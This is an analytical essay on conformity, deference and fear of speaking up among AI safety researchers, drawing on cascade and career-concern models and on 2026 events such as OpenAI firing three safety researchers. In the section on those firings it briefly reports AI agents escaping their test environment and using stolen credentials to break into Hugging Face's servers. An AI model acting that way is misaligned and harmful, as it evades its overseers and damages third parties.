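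Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Answers moved slightly towards concern afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and participants reacted similarly to very different passages. The reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment can't show what a semester's course would do, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. But if the arguments hardly move people who come across them by chance, the people who join AI safety were probably already inclined to accept them. Banerjee suspected the same of the students who became most involved in his group at Columbia.

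A 2022 forecasting tournament produced a result that goes against Field's. Participants estimated various risks and predicted each other's answers, which should be easier for someone who understands the other side's arguments. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting others put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The people who understood their opponents best may therefore have been less worried. But much of the gap could arise just because people with typical opinions, unlike those with extreme ones, can predict others' answers fairly well by assuming that others agree with them.

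If selection explains the agreement, mentors and funders didn't produce it through pressure, but the agreement is also less informative. If only people who lean towards 30% apply, Hanna learns little about the risk from a table full of people who say 30%. To separate selection from influence, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they joined, including those who left.

There is some reason to think that evidence could lead people to agree about AI risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and what would cause what, and seldom about present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risk is small, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled, both consider human extinction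 unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do. They differ on how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. The reasons guests give on a podcast may not be why they hold their views, but at least some of these forecasts can be checked.

### How well the forecasts did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts against what happened. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that has steered many people into AI safety, and some of the forecasts were his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. He thinks you would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months.

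| What people forecast | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
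| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a problem like those of the Millennium Prize, which are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Three of the five formal forecasts he scored fell within the range he had given, and the other two were much too slow. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

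The size of forecasters' errors depends partly on the questions. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a different 2025 survey in which forecasters as a group were about right on benchmarks and underestimated only revenue growth. Some well-known forecasts also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, had AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on things they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July. Progress was still much faster than people who dismissed the scenario as fantasy would have expected.

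This is good news for people in AI safety who expected rapid progress and put up with being called gullible. But Todd didn't score safety researchers as a group, so it isn't quite a test of the field. We also can't learn from a score why anyone held a belief. If Hanna says 2030 because her mentor does, and 2030 turns out to be right, she gets the same score as her mentor.

Being right about the pace of progress also doesn't make someone right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the 2022 tournament once 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field 8.6%. Across all the resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, accuracy had almost no correlation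 with people's estimates of existential risk. The record since 2022 is therefore a good reason to take short timelines seriously, but it doesn't help a student judge whether the risk is 3% or 30%.

### How sensible deference can mislead a group

Deferring can be right for every individual and still leave the group with a wrong answer. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this happens in a model where people face the same choice one after another, and each can see what earlier people chose but not what evidence they had.

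Suppose several fellows take turns saying in public whether a research direction is promising. Before anyone has evidence, yes and no are equally likely to be right. Each fellow has private evidence, perhaps from a small experiment, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The first fellow follows her evidence. If the second fellow's evidence agrees, she gives the same answer. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and we assume she goes with her own.

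Now suppose the first two both say yes. The third fellow can work out that both had evidence for yes. His own evidence favors no, but that leaves him with two pieces against one, and by Bayes' theorem yes is still 70% likely. So he says yes, as he would have whatever his evidence was. The fourth fellow knows this, so she learns nothing from his answer and faces the same choice he did. She says yes too, and so does everyone after her. Even if a hundred people say yes, only the first two answers give the group any information. This is called an information cascade.

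The chance that the first two fellows are both right is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they split, their evidence cancels, and the next two fellows start afresh. Eventually a pair agrees, so the group settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%. If people who are torn toss a coin instead of following their own evidence, this rises to about 25%. Adding more fellows doesn't help, because a cascade has nearly always started by the tenth. By contrast, if 101 fellows wrote down their own verdicts without seeing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 tries.

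No one in this example lies or worries about getting a bad reference. Each later fellow is also right to copy, since copying gives the correct answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% for relying on private evidence. So even if the defenders are entirely correct that juniors should defer, the group can still be much less reliable than its size suggests.

Real cascades are easier to break than this example may suggest. A fellow whose evidence pointed to no and was right 90% of the time should contradict the first two, which would give the others new information. Experiments that everyone can see have the same effect. Cascades also depend on people answering only yes or no. If the third fellow had said "70%" instead of "yes", the fourth could have worked out that the third's evidence pointed to no, because with evidence for yes he would have said "93%". People in AI safety often give probabilities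 and argue about their reasons, which should protect them to some extent. They are more exposed to cascades when they choose a research topic or a fellowship, because others see the choice but rarely the doubts behind it.

### What happens when people also want to fit in

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods, one slightly better than the other, and learn from their own results and those of colleagues they are connected to. Groups with fewer connections were more likely to settle on the better method, though they took longer. When everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can persuade the whole group to drop the better method at once, and then nobody collects the results that would show it is better. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that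 having fewer connections helps only under some assumptions, mainly when the problem is hard. AI risk is probably a hard problem in their sense, though the comparison is loose.

In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, O'Connor and James Weatherall then gave their simulated scientists a preference, other things being equal, for doing what their neighbours do. A scientist who privately thinks the unpopular method is better may use the popular one anyway, so the group never sees the results that the unpopular method would have produced. Conformity generally made these groups worse at reaching an accurate consensus, and sometimes left them permanently split. The simulations don't measure how strong the wish to conform is in any actual fellowship, but they show how it could make the problem of deference worse, because a conformist may carry on as before even after seeing good evidence that could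 sway a cautious learner.

A commenter on Lewis's essay ran a simpler simulation, which is unpublished. Members of a crowd guessed a cow's weight in turn, each combining their own observation with the average of the guesses so far. The more people relied on the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer. But individual guesses were usually most accurate when the average counted for about 78% of each guess, and whenever the crowd deferred less than that, any one member could do better by copying the average outright. Each person therefore has a reason to contribute less of their own observation than the group needs. Elga mentions the same temptation to skip the hard work of thinking and adopt whatever one's peers say.

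### Giving two estimates

Lewis illustrated a risk to his own position with an example. Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely and Beatrice thinks it is 40% likely, so she modestly moves to the average, 60%. Adam doesn't move. Charlie also thinks 40%, but he hears 80% from Adam and 60% from Beatrice. If he averages all three numbers, he gets 60% instead of about 53%, the average of their original opinions, because he has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times.

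The remedy is for people to keep two estimates separate. The first, which some effective altruists call an impression, is what they would think based on the evidence and arguments they have examined themselves. The second is what they believe after taking account of everyone else's views, and is the one to bet on. Lewis thought the impression was usually more useful to announce, because others can combine it with their own without double counting. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* preferred to hear both, and worried that calls for modesty would lead people to announce only the second.

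Hanna could say, "I get 10% from the arguments I've checked, and about 25% once I allow for what my mentor thinks." The others would then know that her 25% partly reflected the mentor's 30%, and the mentor might ask where the 10% came from. The third fellow in line would say that his own evidence pointed to no but that he would bet on yes. If everyone did this, later fellows could count all the evidence and no cascade would form.

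Reporting personal impressions separately from borrowed estimates takes almost no effort, but it depends on honesty. A mentor may be more impressed by a student who seems to have reached 30% alone, so an ambitious student has a reason to present a borrowed estimate as an impression. Impressions can also be less independent than they look if everyone learned the subject from the same reading list. And the impressions of the students who drifted down to 3% and left are still missing.

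## The case that the stronger pressure is against voicing concern about AI

Some people who worry about AI disagree with the critics and think the stronger pressure is against voicing concern. They remember when a student in a machine-learning department who put the risk from AI at 30% sounded gullible, and they note that the richest employers in the field pay people to build AI. In their view, Hanna risks more by sounding alarmed than by sounding calm, at least outside the fellowship lunch.

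### Machine-learning departments before 2023

Until about 2022, many machine-learning researchers dismissed talk of superintelligence as science fiction. A student could work on reliability or robustness without embarrassment, but "safety" and "value alignment" sounded disreputable. Worried students therefore had reason to describe their work in more respectable words and to keep quiet about extinction.

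Most of the evidence for this comes from people's recollections, such as Krueger's "very fringe" and Saphra's comparison with religious recruiters. Responses to a 2016 survey of AI researchers were milder. Respondents considered Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI could do great harm by pursuing badly chosen goals. Most agreed that the argument pointed to an important problem, but more than 60% gave it a low priority for the time being. Their answers don't show how they treated people who studied the problem, because researchers could respect those people while ranking the problem low, or be dismissive in person despite calling it important.

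Some academics objected more to the people voicing concern about AI than to the concern itself. Transformer reports that Krueger wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that unsupported claims on the forum led established researchers to place its users on the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but are very confident. He also wrote that safety researchers outside universities explained not publishing in the usual venues by saying that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy. An academic who had met AI risk only in forum posts could understandably think that nobody had done the research to support the claims, but a careful student who shared the concern would have suffered from the same reputation.

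This pressure is now mostly in the past. Students now want to work on safety, and most people in Field's survey thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Surveys can't show how a particular supervisor treats a student who brings the subject up, so some students may still have good reason to be careful. Others may be hiding their views because they fear an attitude that has mostly disappeared.

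### Pay and publication at AI companies

The average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer. Company employees often also receive shares or options that vest (become theirs to keep) only after a set time. An employee who decides that the company is behaving recklessly therefore has a financial reason to stay and say little. They also have a financial reason to accept the argument that they should stay because a less careful competitor would take the lead if this company stopped, though that argument may be correct.

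Companies also control what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee, who asked Transformer not to name him because he feared retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. Researchers who expected trouble getting clearance wondered why they should start the project at all, so the process could discourage work on AI's dangers without anyone rejecting a paper. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and spoke under his own name, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but thought that would probably be harder now.

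But companies can benefit from alarm too. Transformer argues that their leaders warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the careful people who must build the technology first. An employee contradicts that message by saying that the company's own safeguards are failing or that it should stop, but not by saying that AI might kill everyone.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz,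 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied a week later in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that the company's communications about the firings had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had been normal until then. They argued that if conduct that is normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

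Each of them gave a different account of what had happened:

- Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. The letter says that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that he tried to follow them.
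- Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he did so in discussion with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and the department failed to do so. Later she opened a sensitive email by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

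They also denied leaking information to the press about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI rejected their account. In a statement quoted by Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company called the matter a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. If so, these were more than a few honest misunderstandings,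 but OpenAI didn't disclose the violations.

The two sides may agree on much of what happened. Korbak talked to METR, Balesni shared material with outsiders, and Wang opened the email. The two sides disagree about whether these actions broke the rules and whether they were the real reason for the firings, and outsiders can't settle either question without the documents. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details about former employees, and the three have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct favourably.

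The letter is weak evidence that OpenAI had long punished alarm, since the three say they could raise concerns and disagree openly until the week of the firings. They claim that this has changed. They don't quote any frightened colleagues or say how many there are, though those colleagues probably wouldn't want them to.

### How a firing can silence people whatever its cause

Suppose an OpenAI employee named Omar regularly discusses safety tests with outside evaluators. Before October, he thinks there is a 10% chance that the company would punish someone for doing this honestly. Then he hears about the firings. He thinks they are three times as likely at a company that punishes such work as at one that doesn't, so by Bayes' theorem his estimate rises from 10% to 25%. He still believes OpenAI is probably telling the truth.

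An employee who is concerned about AI may go quiet. If he has $1 million in unvested shares and sees a 2% chance that an email would get him fired, sending it costs him $20,000 on average, not counting his salary or reputation. The email would mostly benefit other people. He could ask permission, but that takes time and draws attention, so he might not write it.

OpenAI's denial rules out one explanation of the firings but doesn't tell Omar which actions to avoid. Because he doesn't know what is forbidden, he has to avoid anything that might be, including some conduct that the company permits and perhaps even wants. If OpenAI had announced that it fired someone for sending a specific type of document without a specific manager's approval, he could stop sending such documents and carry on with everything else. Clear written rules on working with outsiders, which the three asked for, would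 help Omar even if the company was right to fire them.

Warnings from the people OpenAI fired can also discourage others from speaking up. According to Forlini, Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". She was urging colleagues to take a stand, but a nervous reader could interpret the warning as advice to keep quiet. Nobody has published figures on whether OpenAI staff now raise fewer concerns or talk less to outsiders, so this effect is a reasonable prediction but not an established fact.

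### Employees who did speak out

A month before the OpenAI dismissals, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He said publicly that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving the industry. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake, and thought researchers who saw the dangers clearly carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested.

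Coxon's decision shows that leaving can be expensive, but it does not show that Anthropic would have punished him for speaking while he worked there. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. But Hubinger is senior and added that the company was trying its best, so a new employee who said the same thing without that praise might be received differently.

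Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report on the reaction inside Anthropic. In an internal chat, one employee wrote that Coxon had said in public what they had all been saying. So at least some staff could express alarm to colleagues but had been reluctant to do so publicly. About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google also said they used encrypted chats and private dinners to organise efforts to raise awareness of AI's risks. People who felt entirely safe would have less need for encryption, though it is sensible for anyone discussing their employer.

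By then, company leaders were also voicing alarm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that the heads of both companies had made that call within days of Coxon's resignation. This makes it hard to believe that either company punishes people just for being worried. It is much weaker evidence about what happens to someone who shares an embarrassing test result.

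### What a thousand signatures say about fear

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch, and the total later passed 1,300. The letter might seem to show that company employees aren't afraid to voice concern.

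Signing the letter was safer than the number of signers suggests. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and it didn't ask any company to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy expert who had talked to many of the signers and said that they didn't want a pause.

The wording was also mild on purpose. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi praised the letter for saying about as much as it could without losing signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI was less impressed by its statement that a better future is "not guaranteed", which he thought an odd way to describe a field whose experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. Blunter wording would presumably have lost signatures, but some people would have refused to sign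 because they disagreed, not because they were scared.

According to figures quoted by thezvi, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, using LinkedIn for the size of each workforce. These percentages are not a reliable ranking of how free people feel, because the 98% at Google who didn't sign could have been afraid, disagreed with the letter, or never seen it. Mass signing can also result from pressure to sound concerned. At Anthropic, where the chief executive's name was near the top, a junior employee might have worried more about being missing from the list than about being on it.

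Signatures from Meta are better evidence of courage, because any junior employee who signed was taking a position that the boss had just criticized. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

An earlier letter shows that many people who sign a public statement can be wary of being named. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies not to let the Pentagon use their AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers verified the signers but let them stay anonymous. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* found that roughly half of the more than 450 signers did. The anonymous signers may have feared the government or online abuse as much as they feared their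 managers. But a list of only named signers would have left out about half of the people willing to sign.

Open letters can reduce fear as well as reveal it. The February letter argued that the Pentagon's strategy of dividing the companies would work only if "none of us know where the others stand", as Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports. Letters can reduce pluralistic ignorance in the same way. An employee who thought hardly anyone shared her worries could learn from *Pacing the Frontier* that more than a thousand people did, including some of her bosses.

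### People who are too pessimistic, or worried about something else

Some people feel excluded from AI safety because they are more pessimistic than its members. In *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, funnyfranco (2025) complains that the field welcomes only "managed pessimism". According to the essay, people can say that alignment is hard and that we might not survive, but if they say that alignment is impossible and extinction is coming, others stop engaging and treat them as cranks. The essay blames incentives, saying that funders pay for attempts to solve the problem and that nobody builds a career by saying it can't be solved.

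The point about incentives is plausible. A fellowship in alignment research has little to offer someone who thinks all such research is futile, and a researcher who slowly came to that conclusion would have to give up their job as well as their earlier belief. But the evidence that people punish this view is thin. The author acknowledges never having worked in the field, and readers gave the essay a score of −5, which could mean that they disliked its conclusion or found its argument weak. The author also claims that many insiders privately agree, but gives no evidence that any do. Extreme pessimism is hardly taboo either. MIRI has built its reputation on it, and at least one of the leaders in the Summit survey put the risk at 95%.

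Other people feel out of place because they worry about different harms. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, graduate students at Cornell and Stanford, describe feeling like outsiders in technical AI research. They used autoethnography, a method in which researchers analyse their own experience. They recorded 16 hours of conversation over six months, separately looked for themes in the notes, and wrote up their findings as three stories told as "we".

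In the first story, they had to delete patients with unusual records for an undergraduate assignment on predicting insurance risk. They recognised people like themselves among those patients. Students were asked to reflect on who was being left out, but they then had to carry on with the cleaned data, and the automatic grader gave them no way to object. They assumed their unease came from inexperience and that the professors must have thought about the problem. They also found it surprisingly easy to put the concern aside under deadline pressure. Nobody threatened them, so they went along more out of deference and lack of time than fear.

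The second story is closer to social pressure. Early in graduate school, the students began asking colleagues whether computer vision research was helping armies and surveillance. More established researchers encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the technology, and some warned them against becoming "merely" the "ethics person", whose technical skills others would overlook. The students felt that their questions were "impermissible" in many research settings. They also describe the advice as caring, and they don't report losing a place or a grant. A mentor who warns a student about a prejudice may be trying to protect her, but she still learns that the subject is risky.

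The study can't show how common such experiences are. The three researchers supplied the data, interpreted it and wrote it up in a collective voice, so readers can't tell which of them experienced what. Their mentors might remember the conversations differently. As testimony, though, the study describes unusually well how someone can learn to drop a question without being punished for asking it.

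Their third story is set in an interdisciplinary reading group at Stanford's Graduate School of Education, where they finally felt at ease and people welcomed criticism of a paper's values. The group was discussing a paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that traces the pursuit of AGI to eugenics and criticises effective altruism and longtermism. A student from Hanna's AI safety group might have felt uncomfortable in that discussion.

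### One student, several audiences

Hanna could easily meet most of these audiences in one year. Suppose she starts a doctorate in a computer vision lab, keeps in touch with her fellowship mentor, and spends the summer at an AI company. If she voices concern about surveillance, the lab may see her as the ethics person, while her mentor may wonder why she isn't working on extinction. At the company she can probably mention her 30% estimate over lunch, since the chief scientist sounds worried too, but she would think hard before describing an internal test to a friend at METR. The Stanford reading group might welcome her views on surveillance but be uncomfortable with her 30% estimate.

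So the claim that people are afraid to disagree about AI is too vague to be true or false. Anyone who makes it needs to say who is listening, which opinion or action those listeners dislike, and what they can give or withhold. Coxon and the critics of student groups could both be right, because people at a retreat can reward a belief that is awkward to act on inside a company.

Opposite pressures on the same person needn't cancel out, either. Hanna might say 5% to her supervisor and 30% to her mentor, and each would think she agreed with them. If she had to give one answer on a public website, she would probably choose the one that suited whoever was likely to hire her next.

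## Whether disagreeing costs junior researchers their prospects

Giving the answer that suits your next employer makes sense only if the other answer would leave you worse off. Nobody has counted the references, offers or grants that juniors in AI safety have lost by disagreeing. But economists have studied the same problem among managers, policy advisers and stock analysts. In three of their best-known models, people hide what they know even though nobody in charge dislikes dissent.

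### Being wrong alone

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, tried to explain why managers copy each other's investments and ignore good information of their own. In their model, each manager wants employers to think she is able, but doesn't know whether she is. Able managers have useful evidence and the others have only noise. Employers see only what each manager chose and how it turned out, not the evidence. The key assumption, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in *Reputational Herding*, is that smart managers observe "a piece of the same truth". So when something unforeseeable happens, able managers tend to be wrong together, and a manager who is wrong alone looks like a bad one.

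Suppose a mentor is judging two fellows, each 50% likely to be talented. They take turns saying whether a research direction will work, and at the start yes and no are equally likely to be right. Talented fellows all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while an untalented fellow's evidence is no better than a coin toss. The first fellow says yes, but the second has evidence for no. If the mentor takes both answers at face value, Bayes' theorem gives these chances that the second fellow is talented:

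| The second fellow's answer | If the direction works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, like the first | 65% | 46% |
| No | 13% | 53% |

Being wrong barely hurts her if the first fellow is wrong too, but it hurts her badly if she is wrong alone. She also gets less credit for being right alone than for being right together, because disagreement proves that the two fellows can't both be talented. She thinks the direction is as likely to work as to fail, since her evidence and the first fellow's cancel out. On average, the mentor would therefore be about 56% confident in her if she agreed and 33% if she disagreed. So she says yes and doesn't reveal her evidence.

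Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the original article, showed that this can happen even if talented people don't share the same evidence. Suppose everyone starts out 60% confident in yes, and each talented fellow has separate evidence. If the second fellow's evidence cancels the first's, yes is still 60% likely. The mentor would then be 48% confident on average in the second fellow's talent if she said yes, and 42% if she said no, simply because no is more likely to be wrong. In simple cases like this one, fellows who care only about their reputations make the same choices as fellows who care only about being right. We therefore can't tell from watching people copy each other whether they are protecting their careers or in an ordinary information cascade.

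In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a high reputation makes people trust their own evidence more and protects them if things turn out badly. A fellow with a strong record therefore has less reason to copy others than a newcomer, who has neither advantage.

### Guessing what the mentor thinks

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a boss who wants honest work can end up paying for agreement. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model. Suppose a mentor wants to know how often a method for monitoring AI will fail. A fellow can produce a good estimate by working hard, and the mentor has a rougher one. If nobody will learn the true answer, the mentor can check the fellow's work only by comparing the two estimates, so the mentor rewards her when they are close. The fellow soon notices that she can get closer to the mentor's estimate by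 reading the mentor's old posts for an afternoon than by running experiments for a week.

This holds only if the mentor has no better way to check whether the fellow is right. If someone will test the monitoring method next month, the mentor can wait for the result and reward the fellow for being right. Prendergast also found that a firm may do better to drop performance pay so that its workers stay honest. A fellowship with a fixed stipend seems somewhat similar, but the reference at the end is still a reward.

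Overcoming Bias objects that a boss in this position should hide her opinion until the employee has reported, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that these bosses have their own bosses, who think less of a manager whose staff disagree with her. Mentors in AI safety often have a better reason to publish their timelines and risk estimates, since other people want to know them, but publishing also makes the mentor's answer very easy to guess.

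### Honest advice that sounds biased

In the first two models, the junior wants to look talented, whereas the adviser in Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) wants to look unbiased. His example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist, and may discount her advice on everything else.

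The same thing could happen to a junior researcher who advises a funder on a particular danger from AI. Suppose 80% of such advisers are honest, and their evidence is right 75% of the time. The other 20% always call the danger overblown, perhaps because they hope to work at an AI company. If an honest adviser says the danger is small and turns out to be right, the funder's confidence in her honesty still falls from 80% to 75%, because a biased adviser was certain to say the same thing. If she turns out to be wrong, it falls to 50%. If she had called the danger serious, the funder would have been sure she was honest.

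She may therefore exaggerate the danger so that the funder will listen to her next time, even if she only wants it to make good decisions. Morris shows that when future decisions matter enough to advisers, honest advisers give the respectable answer and the funder learns nothing from it.

This worry about reputation can also restrain advisers who really are biased and help the funder identify them. The result also depends on the funder suspecting bias in one direction. If there are only two possible answers and the funder suspects that as many advisers lean one way as the other, honest advisers can safely tell the truth. Inside an AI company, the alarming answer might be the suspicious one, since an employee who calls a model unsafe may sound like someone who would say that about any model.

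An adviser who can prove what she found is safer in Morris's model, but Orzach (2025), in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, shows that proof may not be enough. A fellow who fails to reproduce a famous demonstration of AI deception has hard evidence, but her colleagues may wonder why she looked for it. If biased people are more likely to look, publishing can still damage her reputation, so she may not publish. The problem can disappear if she commits to publishing before she knows the result.

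### Silence without a punisher

A junior researcher can also stay silent because she overestimates the danger of speaking up. Suppose that speaking up is worth 1 to her, and that punishment, such as a lukewarm reference, would be a loss of 10. Speaking up is then worthwhile if the chance of punishment is below 10%. Suppose the true chance is 2%, so she would gain 0.8 on average by speaking up. But she thinks the chance is 15%, so she expects to lose 0.5 and says nothing.

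She could learn from watching others. Suppose another fellow thinks the chance of harm is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, which averages 11%. If he sees one colleague disagree with the mentor and come to no harm, his estimate falls to just over 10%. A second colleague brings it down to about 9%, which is low enough for him to speak. But if every fellow starts at 11%, nobody speaks first. They could all keep quiet for years around a mentor who would nearly always have welcomed disagreement.

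At the true rate, about one in fifty fellows who spoke up would suffer for it, and people would probably hear more about that one than about the other forty-nine. So juniors' fear doesn't prove that mentors punish dissent. A shortage of punished dissenters doesn't prove that dissent is safe either, because people may have been too frightened to try it.

### What happened to analysts, fund managers and forecasters

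Stock analysts' careers can help show whether unusual opinions put people's jobs at risk, because analysts predict companies' earnings and the companies later publish the real figures. Researchers can therefore compare equally accurate analysts to see whether those who strayed further from the consensus were more likely to lose their jobs. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for forecasts far from the consensus, even after allowing for accuracy. The same was true of inaccurate forecasts.

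Marcelino (2015) followed US analysts from 1983 to 2013 in the thesis *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?* and found smaller effects in the same direction. On average, 10.6% of analysts left the data each year, and the least accurate 5% were 1.7 percentage points more likely to leave than everyone else. Bold analysts were also more likely to leave than equally accurate analysts whose forecasts stayed close to the average, though Marcelino calls this tendency slight. It weakened after 2003, when US regulators tightened the rules on conflicts of interest. Marcelino counts analysts as having lost their jobs if they stop appearing in a forecast database, so some of them may have left for something better.

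Fund managers and economic forecasters show a similar difference between young and old. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found that younger managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after poor results, and that they held more conventional portfolios. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), Owen Lamont found that economists made more radical forecasts as they became older and better established.

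Being new to a workplace may matter as well as being young, and a fellow who moves from one three-month programme to another is new every few months. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports that analysts herd strongly after changing employers, with no significant effect on their accuracy.

Conformity doesn't always make forecasts less accurate. Lamont found that older economists were less accurate than their more cautious juniors because radical forecasts tended to be worse. Among stock analysts, however, Clement and Tse (2005) found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones and contained more of what analysts privately knew. A junior who copies the consensus on AI therefore withholds useful information if AI forecasting is more like stock analysis, but may spare others a worse forecast if it is more like economic forecasting.

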